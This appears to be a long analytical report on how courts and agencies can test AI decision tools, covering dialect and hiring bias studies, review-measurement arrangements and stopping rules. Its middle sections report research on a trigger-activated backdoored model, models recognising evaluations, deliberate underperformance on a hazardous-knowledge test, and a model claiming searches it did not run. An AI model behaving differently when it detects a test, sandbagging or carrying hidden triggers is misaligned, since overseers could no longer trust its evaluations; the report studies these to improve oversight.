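*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known bias test involving criminal judgments. The researchers gave 12 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4, hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, in either African American English or standard American English. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. When the researchers specified that the defendant had committed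 first-degree murder, the models favoured a death sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively.

The texts were tweets, and courts do not convict people on the style of their tweets, so these figures do not estimate the effect in a real trial. The study does show that developers can miss a model's bias if they test for it only by asking about race directly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans, the adjectives it most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "intelligent", but when they gave it text in the dialect without mentioning race, the top adjectives included "aggressive" and "ignorant".

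Later studies have found similar prejudice in newer models. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models associated texts in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative housing-related adjectives than texts with the same meaning in standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model compares two texts directly. A test that rates applicants one at a time could therefore understate the bias of a tool that ranks them against each other.

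Training may contribute to the problem. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models frequently gave higher scores to mainstream English than to African American English.

These experiments give a model little information besides style. A real file also contains facts, which may outweigh style. Priest (2026) tested this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, which suggested writers who differed in age, location, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

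Relevant facts affected the decisions at least 49 times as strongly as style did. The rate of monetary awards differed between social groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had accidentally changed a fact, but decisions still differed among the rewrites that passed a check.

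A disagreement rate of a few percent matters more when awards are rare. Suppose a system awards money in 9% of cases, and its decisions differ 5% of the time between two versions of a complaint written in different styles. If each style is the successful one in half of those disagreements, that is 2.5% of all cases. About 28% of successful complainants (2.5 / 9) would therefore have received no money if they had written in the other style. An audit that compared only group averages would not detect this.

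A remedy for bias may also fail to carry over from one system to another. Priest rewrote every complaint in one plain style before the decision. This removed most of the gaps by education and social status in GPT-4o-mini's decisions, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable.

### Hiring tests as a proxy

Hiring experiments are only indirect evidence of how a model will behave in legal use, because an employer can choose freely among qualified applicants while a benefits agency must apply the same statute to everyone. But in both settings a model reads a file about a person and recommends an outcome, often after being told not to discriminate.

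In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. With a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the instruction to avoid bias.

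Every model that became biased favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The dialect studies found racial prejudice in the opposite direction. An agency therefore cannot measure a model's racial bias once, using names, and apply the same correction in every setting.

The added details also interacted unpredictably. With one company's description, asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias, but adding the top-10% instruction brought it back. A reviewer could not have spotted the bias from the model's explanations, because in 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision according to the applicant's apparent race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

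### Narrow training with broad effects

Some behaviour does carry over between settings, occasionally further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the requests said the code was for teaching.

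This is good evidence that a model can have general tendencies that affect unrelated tasks. It also gives an agency a reason to retest a model that it or its supplier has adapted to a particular job. Training a model on old refusal letters, for example, might change how it treats claimants in interviews, although nobody appears to have tested that.

Tests can still miss a general tendency. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Its harmful answers to other questions also appeared only with the trigger, so tests without it would have missed them.

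Karvonen and Marks found that a correction built from simple invented examples carried over to real résumés and realistic prompts. They used the examples to locate the patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and gender, then neutralised those patterns. This reduced bias to below 2.5 percentage points in realistic settings where written instructions had failed. The method requires access to the inside of the model, which an agency that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

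Training a model on one task does not always improve its performance on others. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the forecasts they had practised but did not improve broadly on others. The training also changed the behaviour they were meant to forecast, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Models that can recognise a test

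Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Researchers mainly measure it by searching the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, asking it to classify a transcript as a test or real use, or looking for a difference in its internal calculations between tests and real use.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used the first two methods. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company in which a model had opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, it mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

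A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B in contexts associated with testing and with real use. The researchers used the difference to build a probe, a simple formula that scores how test-like a new prompt is from the model's internal activity. The probe had an AUC of 0.82 on a set of labelled examples. They then applied it to four sets of prompts from research on deception. It classified 37% of one set as test-like and more than 80% of each of the others, reaching 100% in one. Prompt length or special characters alone identified tests much less well, so the probe detected more than formatting.

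Ordinary training can make models mention tests more often. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, Bronson Schoen and colleagues examined an experimental OpenAI model during training to improve its abilities. Its explicit reasoning about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the increase came without any training against scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend).

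OpenAI's more recent figures, from July 2026, show that GPT-5.2 readily recognises conventional tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked the model to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file with a particular name.

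### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Whether a model can recognise tests matters to an agency only if recognising them changes what the model does. Suppose a model gives biased advice in 10% of the cases it does not recognise as tests, and never in cases it believes are tests. It recognises 95% of test cases and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. The developer will measure bias in 0.5% of test cases, but the agency will get biased advice in 9.5% of real ones. If recognition has no effect on the advice, both rates will be 10%.

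The developer cannot use test results alone to tell these situations apart. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a limited set of tests cannot distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it detects some feature common in tests. The feature doesn't have to identify tests reliably. The problem arises whether the model is responding strategically or has picked up habits from test-like prompts.

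Experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues added and removed models' reasoning about being tested and found that such reasoning made the models less likely to take covert actions. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on reasoning models that anyone can download.

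Nguyen and colleagues also told Llama to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Altering the internal signal that their probe had detected restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use restored 83%. The signal that best showed that the model was being tested evidently did not control its answers.

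*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. A developer who finds no mention of testing in a model's reasoning has not ruled out that the model recognised the test or acted on it. In one study described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored better on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested.

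Evaluation awareness is probably a smaller problem for checking asylum summaries than for detecting sabotage. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an artificial environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. When they simulated ordinary programming tasks realistically, models could barely distinguish the simulations from real work, and the best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests. An agency can test a model on closed files that look exactly like its daily work, but a bias test that mentions an applicant's race for no apparent reason is easier to recognise.

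Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a study of Google's Gemini models in which realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. In the hiring experiments, however, realism revealed more bias, so an agency cannot assume that an artificial test will overstate the risk.

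### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make tests realistic by building them from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned content or misleading the user about which tools it had used. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same checks to its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

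Replay was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For banned content, where OpenAI could compare it with a conventional test built from difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and the conventional test 54%.

Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some misbehaviours are far more common than others, so a method can score well just by getting roughly the right order of magnitude. For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay's largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was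 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. An agency normally runs a model inside its own software, so a developer's forecast for ChatGPT may not hold there, even if caseworkers ask questions similar to those of ChatGPT users.

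Replaying conversations largely solved the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. On all three of OpenAI's measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes a similar approach, continuing real working sessions and asking a judge to distinguish the result from a genuine transcript.

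OpenAI's study is the closest thing to a check on whether a language model's tested behaviour carries over to use, but a court or agency can learn little from it about its own cases. It excluded conversations with attached files, business accounts and the API, which other organisations use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. An official tool that summarises case files would probably fall under at least one of these exclusions. The study also measured misbehaviour in general conversation, not whether similar claimants received similar advice.

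No published study appears to follow one language model from testing into operational use in a court or agency and measure the same disposition in both. The Home Office checked its asylum summaries for faults before and after launch, but did not check for bias or deference. Amsterdam measured bias in both testing and a live pilot, but its system was a classifier rather than a language model.

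## Review and testing arrangements that can be checked

A court or agency can measure in its own work whether its reviewers catch errors and whether its test results hold in use, without waiting for researchers to do so. It may have to choose its own measures. In its paper on human oversight, the EDPS describes an urgent need for standard measures of how well reviewers detect and correct errors.

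### Measuring the reviewers

Take an invented office that decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. Software recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on it, which comes to 2,500 hours a year. The office could add six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the office learns | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before seeing the output, in a random tenth of cases | How often the output changes their minds | 250 |
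| 200 planted errors | What share of errors reviewers catch | 150 |
| A log of every decision, with a reason | Where reviewers disagree with the software, and why | 170 |
| 20 minutes per case instead of 15 | Whether more time improves detection | 830 |
| A second reader for 300 random cases | What share of final decisions are wrong | 225 |
| Tracing the cause of each successful appeal | Which faults recur | 40 |

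These estimates assume 15 extra minutes for each early judgment, 45 minutes to prepare and review each planted error, a minute per log entry, 45 minutes per second reading, and an hour for each of 40 successful appeals. Together they require about one full-time post, which adds two-thirds to the cost of review. Half of that increase comes from giving reviewers more time. An office that cannot afford all of these measures should probably start with the second reader, because rereading a random sample of cases can reveal errors that reach claimants, whatever caused them.

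To keep its recommendation from anchoring reviewers, the software can hide it until the reviewer has entered a conclusion, then record whether she changes it. In experiments, deciding first reduced reliance on bad advice but did not eliminate it. The record also helps show how much reviewers defer to the software. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If officers would have reached the same assessment unaided in 93% of cases, there is little sign of deference, but if the figure is 60%, the software is changing the assessment in at least a third of cases. The method works less well for summaries, because a reviewer who has to read the whole transcript first saves no time.

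Planted errors address a different problem: people pay less attention when errors are rare. In X-ray security screening, software inserts fictional threats into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office could similarly change a date in a summary or leave out a fact, as long as the software withdraws the error before any decision takes effect. The EDPS thinks the method keeps screeners alert, but it gives no figures, and a knife in a suitcase may be easier to spot than a missing sentence. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, so a probation service that never imagined swapping OxRec's formulas would not have planted that mistake.

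Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 60%. If her true rate were 36%, she would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and she would catch 12 or fewer about as rarely if it were 81%. The 95% interval for her true rate therefore runs from roughly 36% to 81%, which is too wide to judge her by. If ten reviewers face 20 errors each and catch 120 of the 200, the interval for the office's overall rate narrows to roughly 53% to 67%.

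The office also needs to know how often she overrides correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong and she catches 60% of those, she can override at most about 3.2% of the correct ones under the break-even condition. To show with 95% confidence that her rate is below that limit, she would have to review 94 correct outputs without overriding any.

Managers can use a log to see whether staff repeatedly disagree with the software, but only if staff feel free to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS. A log from such an office would have shown high agreement whether or not the program was accurate. Staff should therefore record their reasons for agreeing as well as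 for overriding, and managers should use the log to examine the software, not to rank staff. Green suggests using such records to look for racial disparities in overrides. He also wants researchers to test whether requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides helps.

Limiting caseloads helps reviewers who have the authority to correct an error but not the time to find it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, and their results don't show how many minutes a benefits office needs for each of its own cases. The office could find out by randomly giving reviewers 15 or 20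 minutes per case and comparing how many planted errors they catch. If the extra five minutes makes no difference, the office can save the 830 hours.

### A second reader and 300 clean cases

A second reader looks for errors that the first reviewer missed. She should decide the case without seeing the software's output or her colleague's decision, because either could influence her. Trained checkers sometimes disagreed in the Los Angeles debt study, so a disagreement does not prove that the first decision was wrong. A third person should settle the differences.

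Suppose the second readers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen cases. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The office can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit. Even at a 1% error rate, the office would make 100 wrong decisions a year.

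The calculation holds only if second readers recognise every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%. The result is also weak evidence about small groups. If 30 of the 300 claimants needed an interpreter, finding no errors in their cases is evidence only that the error rate for people like them is below about 10%. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also points out that sampling usually happens after a decision takes effect, so it may come too late for the person concerned.

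### Why appeals undercount errors

Counting successful appeals is cheaper than sampling but gives a much less reliable error rate. To appeal, a person has to know about the decision, suspect it is wrong, and have the time and evidence to challenge it. People who wrongly receive money have no reason to appeal.

Suppose the office refuses 4,000 claims, 400 of them wrongly. Fifty of the wrongly refused people appeal and 40 win. Another 180 people appeal against correct refusals and lose. The 40 successful appeals are 1% of all refusals and 17% of all appeals. Neither figure is close to the true error rate, which is 10%. A random sample of 300 refusals would contain about 30 wrong ones, or 10%.

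Appeals are more useful for finding causes. When one succeeds, an official can identify the fault, search for other cases with it and reopen them. Australia's government failed to do this with Robodebt. An agency can judge its performance by how long it takes to correct a fault after the first successful appeal, and by how many people it repays who never appealed.

### Testing the software

The easiest test is to check the installed software against the published model. For a risk score, staff can calculate one case by hand, then change one input at a time and confirm that the score changes by the right amount. A few dozen such cases would probably have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas and wrong coefficient. This takes days, and the only acceptable result is an exact match. A commercial language model has no simple formula to check, but an agency can record the model's version, instructions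 and settings, and confirm that staff are using the configuration it tested.

Local validation can show that a score's percentages are wrong for the people the agency serves, as it did for OxRec. The main drawback is that the agency has to wait to learn what happened to people, although past records can shorten the wait. The agency also needs data on enough people. If a score gives 100 people a 20% risk and is right on average, the observed rate could still easily be eight percentage points above or below 20% by chance. With 400 people, the margin falls to about four points.

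An agency can then run the tool silently, on live cases but with its output hidden from the people deciding them. This can expose problems with current data and software that old test files miss. It also shows how often officials' decisions match the tool's output when they haven't seen it, as in the Dane County trial. Silent running delays the benefits of a good tool, and experts have to examine the cases where the output and the official's decision differ. Silent running also cannot show how reviewers will respond to the output when they see it.

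A staged pilot can show how a tool affects decisions if the agency randomly assigns some cases to reviewers with the tool and others to reviewers without it. Starting in one office limits the harm if the tool performs badly. The pilot has to use the same process as the eventual rollout, unlike the Home Office's asylum pilot, where specialists screened the summaries first.

A pilot takes a lot of work if the expected improvement is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3.45%, an agency needs about 2,600 cases in each group. Establishing the right answer in all of the roughly 5,200 cases would take about 3,900 hours at 45 minutes each. A smaller pilot could still detect a large deterioration.

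If the agency uses a language model, it should repeat its tests after every update, using a fixed set of closed cases with agreed answers. It should compare the answers case by case, because the total score can hide new mistakes. If the old version gets 280 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 284, the new version may have corrected 14 mistakes and introduced 10, and those 10 could all concern the same kind of claimant. Experts only need to examine the cases where the answer changed, so repeating the test takes much less work than creating it. The agency's contract should guarantee notice of updates and enough time to test them.

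### When to stop

Before launch, the agency should decide what test result would make it stop using the tool, who will measure it and who must act on it. Otherwise it can explain away a bad result, and these tests protect no one. The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for about seven months after learning of the inspectorate's preliminary findings. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* reports that Britain's deputy prime minister announced a trial of J-AI, a tool to help judges schedule cases, and promised a national rollout if the pilot succeeded. Outsiders can check such a promise only if the government defines success in advance.

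The stopping rule must also cover uncertain evidence. Suppose an agency will tolerate an error rate of 2% and checks 300 random cases. If it stops using the tool only when it is 95% confident that the rate is above 2%, it will stop at 11 errors. If it continues only when it is 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, it will stop at two. The stricter rule makes more sense for a tool that can end someone's income, even though it will sometimes stop a tool that meets the 2% limit.

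### Three ways to demand evidence

Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. For high-stakes decisions, the agency would first have to rule out uses that society should ban outright, then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, unless research shows that it helps them | People decide alone |
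| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm does most or all of the work | People decide, unless research shows that it helps them |

To test whether people and the algorithm work well together, Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, then experiments with practitioners, then monitoring after launch. The experiments with practitioners are essential because judges tend to change their decisions less than volunteers do.

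The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report and get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. He admits that good public participation is still an unsolved problem. A council is well placed to decide whether a use is acceptable, but it would need expert help to judge whether 12 catches out of 20 is good evidence.

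The EDPS starts with the individual reviewer and, following work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. An agency can check the first two by inspecting the software and the third partly through its override log. Intentions are harder to check, and they depend on the employer as well as the reviewer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, staff tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

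The Dutch data protection authority advised that organisations using systems to select people for closer checks must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, then reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In a later letter, it added that selection may have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and must not automatically have other significant consequences (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). These conditions cover the selection itself, which the EDPS's four conditions for reviewers could miss. To check them properly, an organisation also has to examine a random sample of people the system did not select.

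The authority has asked for proof. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, listed the authority's concerns in its response. One was the lack of structural, periodic research into possible discrimination. Another was that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration could not yet show that it was. An agency that had planted errors to test its reviewers and kept records of their first judgments would have evidence to give the authority.

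In England and Wales, judges have kept control of AI in their own work. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* promises strict safeguards and "robust testing". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the judges' central steering group will assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new product or use can proceed. The group will also give people a way to raise concerns. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the judiciary's pilots have examined how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need.

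The group's main strength is its power to stop a tool. In 2020, an external group advised on the algorithm that graded British school exams but had no power to change how the regulator used it, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Judicial control also helps protect the courts' independence from the government, which is often a party to their cases. But neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News reports any error rates from the pilots or a standard that tools must meet. Publishing both would let outsiders check the group's decisions without giving politicians a vote on judges' tools.

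### Delay and untested human decisions

Testing a tool before use delays any benefit to people waiting for decisions. The Crown Court backlog in England and Wales passed 80,000 cases in 2026, according to *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026). The Ministry of Justice estimates that a tool that transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders could save the equivalent of 18,750 days a year. If that is right, a three-month delay would forgo about 4,700 of those days. Meanwhile, officials would continue to make unaided decisions that nobody had tested. Green's proposal is open to this objection because it makes human decisions the default when evidence about an algorithm is inconclusive.

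Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm without keeping its existing process, since it can pursue other reforms. This is true, but the agency still needs to know whether the algorithm would be better than what it does now, so it should also test the decisions its staff make without the algorithm. Second readers can check a sample of these decisions before the agency buys anything, and the agency can measure them again in the comparison group of a pilot. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found bias in their decisions too.

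Much of the testing also causes little or no delay. Checking the installed software takes days, and reviewers can train while the tool runs silently. Logs, planted errors and random second readings continue after launch. An agency can match the tests to the stakes. A transcription tool may need only a short trial if officers can easily check the text against the recording. A program that can stop benefit payments needs much more testing, because one wrong rule can harm thousands of people before the first appeal succeeds.
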